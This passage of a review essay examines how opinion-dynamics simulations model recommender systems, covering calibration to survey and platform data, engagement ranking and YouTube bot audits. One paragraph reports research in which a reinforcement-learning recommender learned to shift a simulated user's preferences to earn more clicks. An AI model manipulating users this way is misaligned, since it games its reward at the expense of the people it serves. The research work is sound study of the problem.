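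Without reposting, runs in which the network separated first still almost always ended in consensus. Among runs that reached consensus, those with content-based recommendation tended to avoid a polarised phase on the way. With reposting, a sizeable share of the runs that separated first ended polarised. A repost can carry an opinion that its sharer finds agreeable but a follower does not, so people also unfollow accounts whose own views are close to theirs. Unfollowing rose by 34 per cent in these runs. The warning about content-based feeds therefore applies mainly when users can also repost.

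The confidence bound in this model determines both which posts influence a user and whom the user may unfollow. Zhao and colleagues kept it at 0.45 in all 1,024 parameter combinations because populations tended to form two camps at around 0.4 and they wanted some cases of consensus as well. This is a sensible way to see differences between recommenders, but it places the population close to a tipping point, where those differences are probably largest.

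### One round of a video feed

Davidson and Ye model something like TikTok's For You page, where a recommender shows one video after another and learns from the user's reactions. Users' opinions and videos both have positions between −1 and 1. A "video" stands for all content with a given stance, so the same user can see it many times.

1. The recommender scores each video for each user. It combines the share of past showings that the user liked, how much of the video the user has watched on average, and the video's share of everybody's recent likes. It then draws one video at random, favouring high scores. An exploitation setting controls how strongly.
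2. The user likes the video, dislikes it or does neither. Liking is most probable when the video is close to the user's opinion.
3. The user watches a fraction w = 1/(1 + e^(−5xs)) of it, where x is the user's opinion and s the video's stance.
4. The user's opinion becomes 0.9 × [ws + (1 − w)x] + 0.1x₀, where x₀ is the opinion the user started with.
5. The like and the watching time go into the next round's scores.

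Suppose a user with an opinion of 0.4 sees a video at 0.8. Under the formulas, the user has a 99 per cent chance of liking the video and watches 83 per cent of it, and the user's opinion moves to 0.70. If likes are spread evenly over ten videos, half the score depends on popularity, and exploitation is set at 7, the recommender is then about 29 times as likely to pick that video as one the user has never seen. On a second showing, the user would watch 94 per cent of it.

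Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 rounds, with 50 runs per setting. The users started either with mostly near-neutral opinions or divided into two opposed camps. Polarisation was measured by dispersion, the average distance from the mean opinion, and radicalisation by the average squared opinion. With 21 stances available, the neutral population became more polarised and more radical as the recommender relied more on proven successes (exploitation). At high exploitation, dispersion rose by 34 per cent and radicalisation by 69 per cent. The divided population became slightly less polarised and less radical.

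Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more vulnerable than divided ones. Part of the difference may come from their different starting points. The radicalisation measure rises 69 per cent in the neutral population, from about 0.14 to about 0.24, and falls from about 0.27 in the divided one. The recommender may be moving both populations towards a similar spread of opinions.

The results also depended on how many stances the videos covered. When the only videos were at −1 and 1, both populations became much more extreme. With three to nine stances, one video tended to go viral and opinions gathered around it, which was most helpful when a neutral video was available. With 11 or more, most users found a video near their own view and opinions changed little.

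Viral content reduced polarisation. When popularity counted for more than half of a video's score, one video took over, and dispersion and radicalisation both fell sharply. Below half, personal tastes dominated and both measures rose, especially from a neutral start. The recommender counts likes from the whole population, so usually only one video can take over, and in populations balanced around zero that video is usually near the middle. If an extreme video took over instead, dispersion would still fall because opinions would converge, and only the radicalisation measure would show that they had moved to an extreme.

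The model uses Friedkin and Johnsen's opinion rule, which keeps users attached to their first opinions and has no confidence bound, so every video pulls every viewer's opinion toward it at least a little. A user at 0.4 who gets a video at −0.8 will most likely not like it and will watch only about a sixth of it, but still moves to 0.22. One neutral video can therefore draw both camps toward it, whereas the moderate outlet in Pansanella and colleagues' bounded-confidence model couldn't influence people near the extremes. The two models lead to different conclusions about promoting moderate content, and the most obvious reason is the opinion rule.

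The watching formula also favours extreme videos. A user with an opinion of 0.4 watches 69 per cent of a video that matches their opinion and 88 per cent of a video at 1. Among videos on their own side, users therefore watch the most extreme one longest, and it pulls their opinion hardest. Every user watches 50 per cent of a neutral video, which Davidson and Ye list as a limitation. They repeated their runs with users who gave new content a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.9 and saw the same patterns, but weaker.

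*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds creators who adjust what they make to the audience they reach. Users also influence each other through a social network and, again, keep some attachment to their first opinions. The recommender offers each user the creators closest to a chosen reference point. If that point is the user's own opinion, which maximises satisfaction in this model, creators drift into clusters and users' opinions cluster more too. The clustering measure compares each user's distance to their own group with their distance to the nearest other group, so it tracks fragmentation more than issue polarisation.

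### One recommendation for everybody

A platform could also send the same message to all users. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) study this case mathematically in *On personal recommendations in social networks*. The recommender has no information about individual users and repeatedly sends them all the same number, u, between 0 and 1, on an opinion scale from −1 to 1. In each round, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' mean opinion and their response to the recommendation, u × exp(−c(u − x)²), where x is the user's current opinion and c measures how quickly acceptance falls with distance. The response equals u when the user already agrees with the recommendation and shrinks towards zero as their opinion gets further from it.

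A population that already agrees on x stops moving when x equals the response. This is always true at x = u, the position the platform recommends. For c = 4, a second stable outcome appears once u exceeds 0.7835. At u = 0.9, the stable outcomes are 0.9 and about 0.05, with an unstable point between them at about 0.55. A population that starts above 0.55 rises to 0.9, and one that starts below it falls to about 0.05. People who agree on 0.5 would therefore end up close to neutral if the platform kept recommending 0.9, but would rise to 0.7 if it recommended 0.7. Grünter and colleagues conclude that pushing harder can be counterproductive.

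That conclusion depends on how the model treats a rejected recommendation. The response falls to zero, and the formula averages that zero in as if it were an opinion, so every rejection pulls the user towards neutral. If the response were x + exp(−c(u − x)²)(u − x) instead, a distant message would have little effect. The only resting point for an agreeing population would then be u, and the second outcome would disappear. With a hard confidence bound, people out of range would stay where they were. Under either alternative, a strong recommendation would not drive people away from it.

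Grünter and colleagues also work out the best message for each individual when the recommender knows everyone's opinion. The message should be a little closer to 1 than the user's current opinion, at about 0.68 for someone at 0.5. They prove that repeatedly sending such messages eventually brings everyone's opinion to 1. A recommender that overestimates how open people are may fail, because its messages are too far from their current opinions.

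### Recommenders that learn to change their users

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to maximise reward over time, and a recommender trained this way could get more reward by changing what its users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering and demonstrate it in a small simulation. Their recommender tracks a user's clicks on left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts, chooses 30 posts one at a time, and gets a point per click. It learned to test a left-leaning user's tastes first, then show mostly right-wing posts that the user rarely clicked, and finally switch to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The strategy relies on repulsion, which Kasirzadeh and Evans built into the simulation, so that each post from the opposing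 side makes a partisan user more likely, on average, to click posts from their own side. Without repulsion, showing opposing posts would only have lost clicks. A simple policy that tried posts at random and then stuck with the most-clicked source got about as many clicks, but training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy. Carroll and colleagues (2021), as Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their work, try to estimate the preference shifts a recommender induces and change the training objective to discourage them. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that large platforms such as Facebook had begun to adopt reinforcement learning, whereas De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe its use in recommenders as still largely experimental.

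## The case for fitting the models to data and testing platform designs on them

Most researchers who added recommenders to opinion models picked their parameter values by hand, which is enough to show what could happen. A regulator, or a company about to change its feed, needs to know what probably will happen. Other researchers believe the same models could help predict this if their parameters are fitted to data.

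### Crash tests for feeds

Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, propose that companies test new ranking algorithms on simulated populations, much as car makers must crash-test new cars before they go on the road. The law could require a company to show that an algorithm does no harm in the simulation before real users get it. They also mention drug development, where software predicts how a substance will travel through the body before any animal or person takes it. That is probably the better comparison, because the software only screens candidates and trials still follow.

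A calibrated model could also help determine how much a platform contributes to existing polarisation. Climate modellers estimate the contribution of air travel by running a climate model with and without its emissions. Keijzer and Mäs propose a similar comparison, running an opinion model with strong and with weak personalisation. They expect companies to dispute the assumptions of any model that makes their products look harmful. They would consider that progress, because companies would have to research those assumptions to win the argument.

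The strongest reason for such tests is that experiments on live platforms are rare, short and mostly controlled by the companies. In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed, then the main information source of 2.2 billion users, to favour posts that attract comments and shares. Nobody outside the company could test the change beforehand. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) cites leaked internal documents as evidence that confrontational exchanges and misinformation increased afterwards.

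Researchers outside the platforms can run some experiments. In one that Keijzer and Mäs describe, researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for about a month before the 2018 US midterm elections, and the users' views of Donald Trump became no less extreme. But this experiment compared using Facebook with not using it, and comparing one ranking with another usually takes the company's help. The rest of the network also carried on as before, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once. A month may also be too short, because in one of Keijzer and Mäs's simulations polarisation stayed low for a long time and then grew rapidly.

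Some researchers think theory alone cannot show how recommender systems affect opinions, because competing rules for how people change their opinions predict opposite effects of personalisation. They therefore call for fitting the models to data and checking them.

### Four feeds on a simulated French Twitter

Chavalarias and colleagues have come close to running such a test. They built a Twitter-like network from the retweets and quotes of politically active French accounts in autumn 2021. Simulated users post, read and share messages, and their opinions change after they share someone else's message. Users drop accounts they keep disagreeing with and follow a friend of a friend instead. The researchers estimated from real tweets how often people post, how much of what they post is negative and how much more readily users stop to read negative messages.

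They then gave this population four feeds. Three rank messages by the predicted chance that the user will share them, based on how negative the messages are, on the popularity of messages and authors, or on both. The fourth shows the newest messages first. The engagement-ranked feeds overexposed users to negative content, by up to 300 per cent, and left opinions more polarised. These feeds also concentrated influence, and the most toxic users were more than twice as common among the top 1 per cent of influential accounts as in the whole population.

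A regulator would want this kind of answer, but it has two weaknesses that would affect any such test run by outsiders. Platforms keep the inputs of their recommenders secret, so the three engagement-ranked feeds are informed guesses. The data also come from a platform that already had a recommender. Chavalarias and colleagues started from retweets instead of follower lists because Twitter may never show users the posts of some accounts they follow. An engagement-ranked feed had therefore helped shape the network on which they tested the chronological feed.

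### How calibration works

The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) distinguishes calibration (estimating plausible parameter values from data) from validation (testing a model's predictions against data). Modellers haven't always kept the two terms separate. One way to calibrate a model to population-level data, close to the method in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (Moor-Smith and Carpentras, 2026), is as follows.

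1. Measure a population's opinions at several dates, with surveys or by scoring posts, and turn each set of answers into a distribution.
2. Pick values for the free parameters. For the Deffuant–Weisbuch model these are the confidence bound ε, the convergence rate μ and the number of meetings between one survey and the next. Start the agents from the first distribution and run the model.
3. Compute a distance between the simulated distribution and the one that the next survey measured. If the model involves chance, average over several runs.
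4. Change the parameter values and repeat until the distance stops falling.
5. Check the winning values on later surveys that played no part in the search.

The choice of distance between the real and simulated opinion distributions matters. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average shift in opinion that would turn one distribution into the other. If all the real people are at 0.5, this distance is 0.1 when all the simulated people are at 0.6, and 0.5 when they are all at 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common, would be 1 in both cases, because it depends on how many people hold each opinion and not on how far apart the opinions are.

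A distance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Moor-Smith and Carpentras use the no-change model, which forecasts that the next distribution will equal the last one. If that forecast misses by 0.02 and the fitted model misses by 0.03, the fitted model is less accurate than assuming no change.

Many studies use opinion data from only one date, so they don't compare the model with later surveys. They start the agents with invented opinions, run the model until the opinions settle, and compare the result with the data.

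### Fitting a snapshot

*The drivers of online polarization* (Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi, 2022) fits a model to data from four platforms. Its 5,000 agents are connected in a random network, with about six friends each. When an agent is active, a simulated feed, described by three numbers, selects which friends it hears from, and the agent moves 30 per cent of the way to those friends' weighted average opinion.

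- The radius is the distance either side of the agent's own opinion within which the feed shows friends.
- The shift slides this window towards whichever end of the scale the agent already leans to.
- The discount strengthens the links to friends the feed has shown and weakens the links to the rest, each time by the same proportion.

Suppose an agent at 0.6 has equally strong links to friends at 0.45, 0.55 and 0.85, and the radius is 0.2. Without a shift, the feed shows opinions from 0.4 to 0.8, so the agent hears the friends at 0.45 and 0.55 and moves to 0.57. With a shift of 0.1, the feed shows opinions from 0.5 to 0.9, so the agent hears the friends at 0.55 and 0.85 and moves to 0.63 instead.

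Two further parameters set the shape of the distribution of starting opinions. Valensise and colleagues tried 900 combinations of the five parameters and compared each result with the data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They paired each user's opinion with the average opinion of that user's neighbours, so a simulation had to reproduce the echo chambers as well as the spread of opinions to match the data.

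| Platform | Topic of the data | Settings that fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Vaccines | Fairly high radius, shift and discount |
| Twitter | Abortion | Small radius; starting opinions also matter |
| Reddit and Gab | Politics and news | Mild feed effect; starting opinions matter most |

Valensise and colleagues ran the same procedure on two models by other groups. No model did well on all four platforms. The model by Fabian Baumann and co-workers did well on all but Facebook, where it missed the extreme polarisation that Valensise and colleagues' own model captured.

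Valensise and colleagues suggest that the contrast between Facebook and Twitter in the table might reflect different algorithmic filtering. It might equally reflect the difference in topic, vaccines versus abortion. They also interpret the Facebook result as a sign of strong algorithmic filtering, which is hard to reconcile with the high radius, because a high radius by itself means that the feed hides little.

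In *A data-driven kinetic model for opinion dynamics with social network contacts*, Albi, Calzola and Dimarco (2025) fitted a kinetic model to tweets about Donald Trump from the days after Twitter readmitted him in November 2022. A kinetic model uses the mathematics of gases to follow how a whole distribution changes as individuals "collide" in pairs. In this one, each agent has an opinion between −1 and 1 and a number of followers. The researchers scored the tweets with VADER, a program that rates the emotional charge of words, slang and emoticons, dropped those that scored exactly zero and used the remaining scores as the agents' opinions. This is a crude measure of opinion, since an angry tweet about Trump's ban and an angry tweet about his return can both score as negative.

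They fitted four parameters and got 0.63 for the scale of the confidence bound, 0.20 for the effect of follower counts on the bound, 2.31 for the effect of follower counts on the strength of influence, and 9.75 for the amount of random opinion change. With these values, a user with 100 followers listens to one with a million across an opinion gap of up to 0.60, while the popular user listens to the other only across a gap of up to 0.48. At the same gap, the popular user's influence is about 13 times stronger. The fit was close. The simulated and measured distributions differed by 0.064 on a measure that adds up the differences at every opinion, so about 3 per cent of the agents would have to change their opinions for a perfect match. But the fitted effect of follower counts on the bound was almost at 0.2, the lowest value the search allowed, so a wider search might have found different values.

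*Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions* (Gestefeld and Lorenz, 2023) is the largest exercise of this kind. It fits a model to 1,235 distributions of answers to the seven European Social Survey questions about trust in institutions, covering different countries and years. Agents in the model meet in random pairs. An agent may move towards the other's opinion, become more positive or negative because the other is, or change for reasons of its own. The model replaces the sharp confidence bound with motivated cognition, which makes influence weaker as opinions differ more. It reproduced most of the distributions closely, and motivated cognition was crucial to that, which gives some support to the idea behind the confidence bound. It did worse with people who give extreme or exactly neutral answers. The model has no recommender, so the results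 bear on how people influence each other but not on the effect of feeds.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Agent-based modellers call it equifinality when different models, or different parameter values in one model, lead to the same output. In Sîrbu and colleagues' simulations, two camps form at ε = 0.2 with random meetings and also, in most runs, at ε = 0.32 with a matching bias of 1.6. A researcher who found two camps in a survey could fit either setting. In the first, the users are narrow-minded and no recommender is involved, so switching off a recommender would do nothing. In the second, the users would have agreed without the recommender. A test of a platform design on the fitted model could therefore pass or fail the same feed, depending on which setting the parameter search found.

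Valensise and colleagues had this problem too. In all three models, many settings fitted each platform almost as well as the best one, so they describe a platform by the best 5 per cent of settings, which is 45 of the 900. This is a fair way to report the uncertainty, but it doesn't cover the possibility that the model has the wrong rules, in which case all 45 settings are wrong.

Another problem is working out what a fitted parameter represents. Valensise and colleagues say they took the limit on interaction that the bounded-confidence model places in the user's mind and assigned it to the feed. A snapshot of opinions can't show whether the software hid a disagreeing friend or the user saw the friend's post and ignored it. Baumann and co-workers' model decides who connects with whom using the same formula as Sîrbu and colleagues' matching bias, but Baumann and co-workers meant it as homophily,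 people's own preference for similar company. A fitted value of 1.5 could therefore describe a recommender, its users or some mixture. The strong pull of popular accounts in the Trump model is also ambiguous. Albi and colleagues justify it partly by noting that platforms show popular users' posts more often, so it combines how often people see an influencer with how far the influencer persuades them.

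Inventing the starting opinions gives the modeller even more freedom to make the model fit. On Reddit and Gab, the starting distribution mattered more than anything the feed did, which suggests that the model fitted these platforms largely because it started close to the opinions it was meant to reproduce. Albi and colleagues started users with more than 7,500 followers in a cluster around −0.5 and spread everyone else evenly. They had no measurements of opinion from before Trump's return to check this against.

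*Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) describes it as common practice in the field to try a range of parameter values and choose those whose output best resembles the data. Borile and colleagues complain that such calibration is often manual and subjective.

### Data on change over time

Defenders of calibration reply that one should fit the model to how opinions change over time. Many parameter settings may lead to two camps, but fewer will reproduce the path a population took to get there. Data on change can also rule out some models entirely. Pairwise compromise never changes the average opinion, so a real swing in the average rules out the plain Deffuant–Weisbuch model at any value of ε. Monthly Spanish surveys on immigration from January 2023 to April 2024 supply data of this sort, and *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions*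 (2025) reports a search for the parameter values with which three opinion models best reproduce the swings in those surveys.

Following the same individuals narrows the choice further. If 40 per cent of people trust the government and 40 per cent distrust it in two successive years, nobody may have changed their mind, or a tenth of each side may have swapped places. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, can tell these cases apart. Gestefeld and Lorenz extended their calibration to the Swiss Household Panel, whose participants report their trust in the government every year. They found close agreement between simulated agents and real respondents, although the misfit at extreme and neutral answers remained.

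A panel could in principle also separate the two explanations of a divided public. With ε at 0.2, μ at 0.5 and random meetings, an agent who is influenced moves by up to 0.1 at a time. With a matching bias of 1.6, most partners in an evenly spread population are within 0.05 of the agent's own opinion, so most of its moves are 0.025 or smaller. A yearly survey with an 11-point answer scale would miss most moves that small. Records of what each person saw and what they thought afterwards would be much better, though estimating parameters from individual interactions has its own difficulties.

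Matching change over time is also harder than matching a single moment. Albi and colleagues fitted the Trump tweets at one moment, then tried to follow tweets about climate change over five days in August 2018 with one set of parameters. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.489 on a scale of length 2, so agents were on average about a quarter of the scale away from where the data would put them. They acknowledge large differences on some days. They also had to decide how much model time passes in a day. They placed 13 to 16 August at times 1 to 4 and 18 August at time 11, although even spacing would have put it at 6. Because this timing is adjustable, a slow change in opinion could mean either that a recommender is holding agreement back or that people seldom talk.

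Fitting these models to data works only where opinions change. Moor-Smith and Carpentras generated artificial data from four models, including the Deffuant–Weisbuch and Hegselmann–Krause models, and used search software to look for the parameters. Where opinions had changed a lot, the software found values that reproduced the changes about as well as the true ones did. Where they had changed little, it tended to choose settings that kept opinions nearly constant, either by putting ε close to zero, so that people met without influencing each other, or by allowing almost no meetings. Both settings produce the same result, which is close to what many real surveys show from one year to the next. The four models also failed to forecast real surveys.

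## The case that the models leave out what recommenders do

Fitting a model to better data helps only if the model includes the thing being studied. If a formula that pairs like-minded people describes a recommender poorly, a regulator would learn little about a feed even from a well-measured matching bias. No single critic makes this whole case. Researchers who build opinion models make the general argument, and people who study real feeds supply most of the specifics.

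### Doubts from inside the field

Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, reviewed the main families of opinion models and concluded that the literature could not yet reliably explain or predict real cases. Two of the co-authors, Deffuant and Lorenz, had worked on bounded-confidence models. The problem was partly that there were too many rival explanations, and even a small change to a model's rules can alter the result. Flache and colleagues complained that many publications add more to the number of models than to the understanding of influence.

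Carpentras (2025), in *Mass Validation of Opinion Dynamics Models*, has since argued that researchers have never tested most of these models against real-world data. The physicist Pawel Sobkowicz, in *Whither Now, Opinion Modelers?*, adds that the models agree with data only qualitatively at best and need to handle the content of messages. Content is especially important for studying recommender systems because a feed selects messages, and a bounded-confidence model represents each message only as a number.

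Simulations of recommenders that contain no political opinions have similar problems. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compares four simulations of "filter bubbles", in which users see an ever narrower range of content that matches their tastes. In two, the recommender caused the narrowing. In the other two, users' own preferences and behaviour caused it, and in one of these, recommendations could prevent a narrowing that would otherwise occur. But some of the studies measured whether one person's choices narrow over time, and others measured whether different people end up choosing the same things. A recommender could widen each person's choices while making everyone's choices alike.

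Winecoff and colleagues also spent months reproducing one of the four studies, which measured how much more alike similar users' choices become than they would under an ideal recommender that knows everyone's true tastes. The original study identified similar users from the algorithm's latest estimate of their tastes, and every algorithm it tested made users' choices more alike than the ideal recommender did. The replicators at first paired users by their true tastes instead, a difference of one line of code among hundreds, and two of the algorithms then made users' choices less alike than the ideal recommender did.

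### Engagement is not agreement

On X, formerly Twitter, about 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, but each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. X's software removes illegal posts, picks a set of candidates and ranks them. X earns its money from advertising, so it ranks the candidates by predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies, reposts and time spent.

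A post can earn engagement by annoying people. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friendly post and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. For an infuriating post, both chances are 1 per cent. With weights of 1 and 27, the friendly post scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 and the infuriating one scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28, so the infuriating post ranks higher. If it also comes from somebody whose opinions are further from the user's, Sîrbu and colleagues' matching formula would rank the friendly post higher.

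*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* had already linked hostility towards political opponents with higher engagement on Facebook and Twitter. That evidence was correlational, and people who engage with angry posts may simply follow angry accounts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) addressed this by comparing two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

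The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the ranked political tweets, and readers rated these tweets as less worth seeing than the newest ones. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the roughly twenty tweets per person by what users said they wanted to see. This third feed was less hostile than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. A recommender that favours similar opinions therefore looks more like this feed than like Twitter's.

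Epstein and colleagues found a comparable gap among 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the basic values, such as tradition or caring, in each post. The values in posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's own (an average rank correlation of 0.30), while the values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans. Because the study measured values rather than opinions on issues, it doesn't prove that people see more opposing opinions.

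Similarity still plays some part. Users' likes and reposts did fit their values, and Chavalarias and colleagues found that the best predictor of sharing was how often the user had interacted with the author before. But in a bounded-confidence model, meeting an opponent either has no effect or brings their opinions closer, so a feed full of arguments would look harmless or even helpful.

A formula based on distance also treats both ends of the opinion scale alike. In a randomised experiment described in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a newest-first feed and compared them with users of its ranked feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Biased matching with pairwise compromise leaves average opinion unchanged for any value of γ.

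### The user chooses too

In the matching-bias model, the software picks each agent's partner, and the agent's only influence is that it ignores anyone whose opinion is more than ε from its own. On YouTube, people also influence what they see by searching, subscribing and skipping videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used automated accounts to try to separate the effect of users' choices from that of the recommender.

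1. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history, so YouTube had the same information about each.
2. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched.
3. The other three took only YouTube's suggestions: the top "up next" video, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage.

The researchers repeated this for 125 histories, 93 of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. On average, the bots that relied on suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the number of far-right videos in the history. A separate run with far-left viewers gave similar results.

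If much of the similarity comes from people's own choices, a simulation that sets γ to zero removes the effect of those choices along with the recommender's, and so overstates what a platform could achieve by changing its feed. YouTube's suggestions also lag behind changes in taste, whereas the matching formula responds at once. When bots switched from far-right to centrist videos, the sidebar took about 30 videos to catch up, and the homepage still offered an occasional far-right video after 90.

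The experiment measured viewing, not opinions, and covered only desktop use after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. I think a larger limitation is that the real histories came from people who were seeing YouTube's suggestions all along, so the copied path doesn't reflect their preferences alone.

### Creators respond to what the feed promotes

Agents in the basic model reveal their true opinions, so nobody can end up more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. But creators who want an audience may exaggerate. Suppose the highest opinion in a population is 0.7, and the person who holds it starts posting at 0.9 after noticing that such posts spread further. With ε = 0.35 and μ = 0.5, a reader at 0.6 who sees one of these posts moves to 0.75, which is higher than anyone's original opinion.

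It is unclear how often people learn to write what the ranking rewards. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility as a limitation of their own study. If people have learned to do this, the newest-first feed already contains more of what the ranking rewards, and comparing it with the ranked feed understates the ranking's effect. Experiments that change the feed for only some users also miss this part of the effect.

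### Dislike can grow while opinions stay put

A civil post and an insulting post that take the same position on immigration are identical in a bounded-confidence model, though readers don't treat them the same way. People in the 2023 study felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from Twitter's ranked feed than after reading the newest tweets, and slightly better about their own side. They answered tweet by tweet, so the feelings may have faded within the hour. Still, a ranking could have these effects for years without changing anyone's position on an issue.

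The two kinds of polarisation also responded differently in the experiments reported in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025), in which people in Germany and the United States read news about migration. Compared with randomly chosen articles, articles slanted towards readers' own politics increased issue polarisation among moderates in both countries, but the researchers found no such pattern for affective polarisation. In Germany, a balanced selection reduced affective polarisation among moderates and increased it among people with extreme views.

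### What "no recommender" means

Sîrbu and colleagues compare their recommender with random pairing across the whole population, which no platform would offer if it switched its recommender off. The obvious fallback is a newest-first feed of the accounts a user follows, as in Twitter's experiment. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by giving each followed account a share of the user's attention equal to its share of the posts over a given period. If a user follows three accounts that post 30, 10 and 10 times, the accounts get 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the user's attention.

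The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In the earlier example, agents A, B and C start at 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70, with ε = 0.35 and μ = 0.5. They split if A and B meet first and agree if B and C meet first. Suppose that A and B follow each other and nobody follows C.

| Situation without the recommender | Chance of a split without it | Chance of a split with it (γ = 1) | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
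| Anyone may meet anyone | 50% | 60% | 10 points more division |
| Agents meet only accounts they follow | 100% | 60% | 40 points less division |

The recommender behaves identically in both rows. It looks divisive next to random pairing, but unifying next to the follow feed because it sometimes introduces C to the others. If B and C also followed each other, the second baseline would fall to 50 per cent and the recommender would look divisive again. Whether it looks divisive or unifying therefore depends on how one-sided people's follow lists are, which researchers can measure. As Milli and colleagues point out, people tend to follow accounts they have seen in their feeds, so earlier ranking has helped to shape those lists, as it did in the French Twitter data.

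Real data from YouTube show a similar reversal. Earlier audits used bots that followed a series of recommendations, found a partisan slant and held the recommender at least partly responsible. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommended videos with what the same viewers went on to watch, and found that the recommender had a moderating influence.

Two feeds can also differ in how much people see. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reports simulations with language models as users. In the baseline, users had contact only with their network neighbours. Recommendations raised polarisation, but they also gave users more posts per step. When the researchers stopped each run at the same total number of posts, the differences shrank but didn't vanish.

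### The modellers' reply, and what it costs

Modellers can answer that a simple model is supposed to omit things. Despite their criticism, Winecoff and colleagues defend that position with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. It barely resembles a real city, but it shows that one preference about neighbours is enough to produce segregation. They contrast it with a working scale model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s. That model had to match the real currents because the engineers were using it to test a particular proposed dam.

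The defence works for simplified background detail but less well for a simplified recommender, because the simulation is meant to test the recommender's effects.

The other reply is that modellers can add whatever is missing, and some have. Davidson and Ye's recommender learns from likes and watching time, and the creators in Schüepp and colleagues' model adapt to their audience. Chavalarias and colleagues used a newest-first baseline and set all but two of their parameters from data, and they report that those two don't affect the results. In their model, a feed that ranked on negativity alone showed users 26 per cent more negative content on average than the newest-first feed.

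Each addition brings numbers that somebody has to supply.

| Addition | Numbers it needs | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-first feed | Who follows whom; how often each account posts | Both, where the platform's data are open |
| Engagement ranking | The weight of each kind of response; the chance of each response for every mix of opinion gap and tone | Twitter published weights in 2023; the chances are mostly guesses |
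| User choice | How much of the similarity in a feed comes from the user | Estimates for viewing on YouTube, not for opinions |
| Creator response | How quickly creators adapt, and how far they will stray from their own views | Little or nothing |
| Hostility | How much a hostile post increases dislike, how long that lasts, and whether dislike lowers ε | Immediate reactions only |

The list grows quickly in Koley and Digrajkar's *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025). A simulated user's decision to follow somebody depends on three coefficients, which Koley and Digrajkar chose by a grid search over five values each (125 combinations) to match data from the social network Mastodon. The simulation also needs posting rates for two types of user, their sensitivity to welcome and unwelcome content, a neutral point between the two, and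 a threshold and steepness for sharing. The simulated content creators still post according to their own tastes, regardless of what the recommender promotes. Koley and Digrajkar describe their percentages as illustrative, not as forecasts for any platform.

More parameters also make a model harder to explore. Testing ten values each of ε, μ and γ means running 1,000 combinations, and five more parameters raise that to 100 million. The newest-first baseline is by far the easiest item in the table to add, because it adds no psychological assumptions. A study meant to measure a platform's effect should include it.

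## Do people change their opinions the way the rule says?

Whatever a modeller adds to a simulated recommender, the simulated users still need a rule for responding to what they see, and that rule can decide the result, as it did in the conflicting findings on moderate content. Researchers can test such rules on real people by asking for an opinion, showing the person somebody else's, and asking again. The bounded-confidence rule makes three claims:

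- People move towards opinions close to their own.
- Beyond a certain distance, another person's opinion has no effect on them.
- No opinion pushes them away, however distant it is.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true, and the review *Opinion dynamics* treats attraction, the bias towards similar people and distancing as separate mechanisms. Together, the claims imply that the shift in a person's opinion grows with their partner's distance up to ε, then drops to zero. If ε is 35 points on a 100-point scale and μ is 0.2, a partner 30 points away moves a person by 6 points, and a partner 40 points away doesn't move them at all. If the claims are true, an experiment that covers enough distances should find this drop.

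### Where the cut-off comes from

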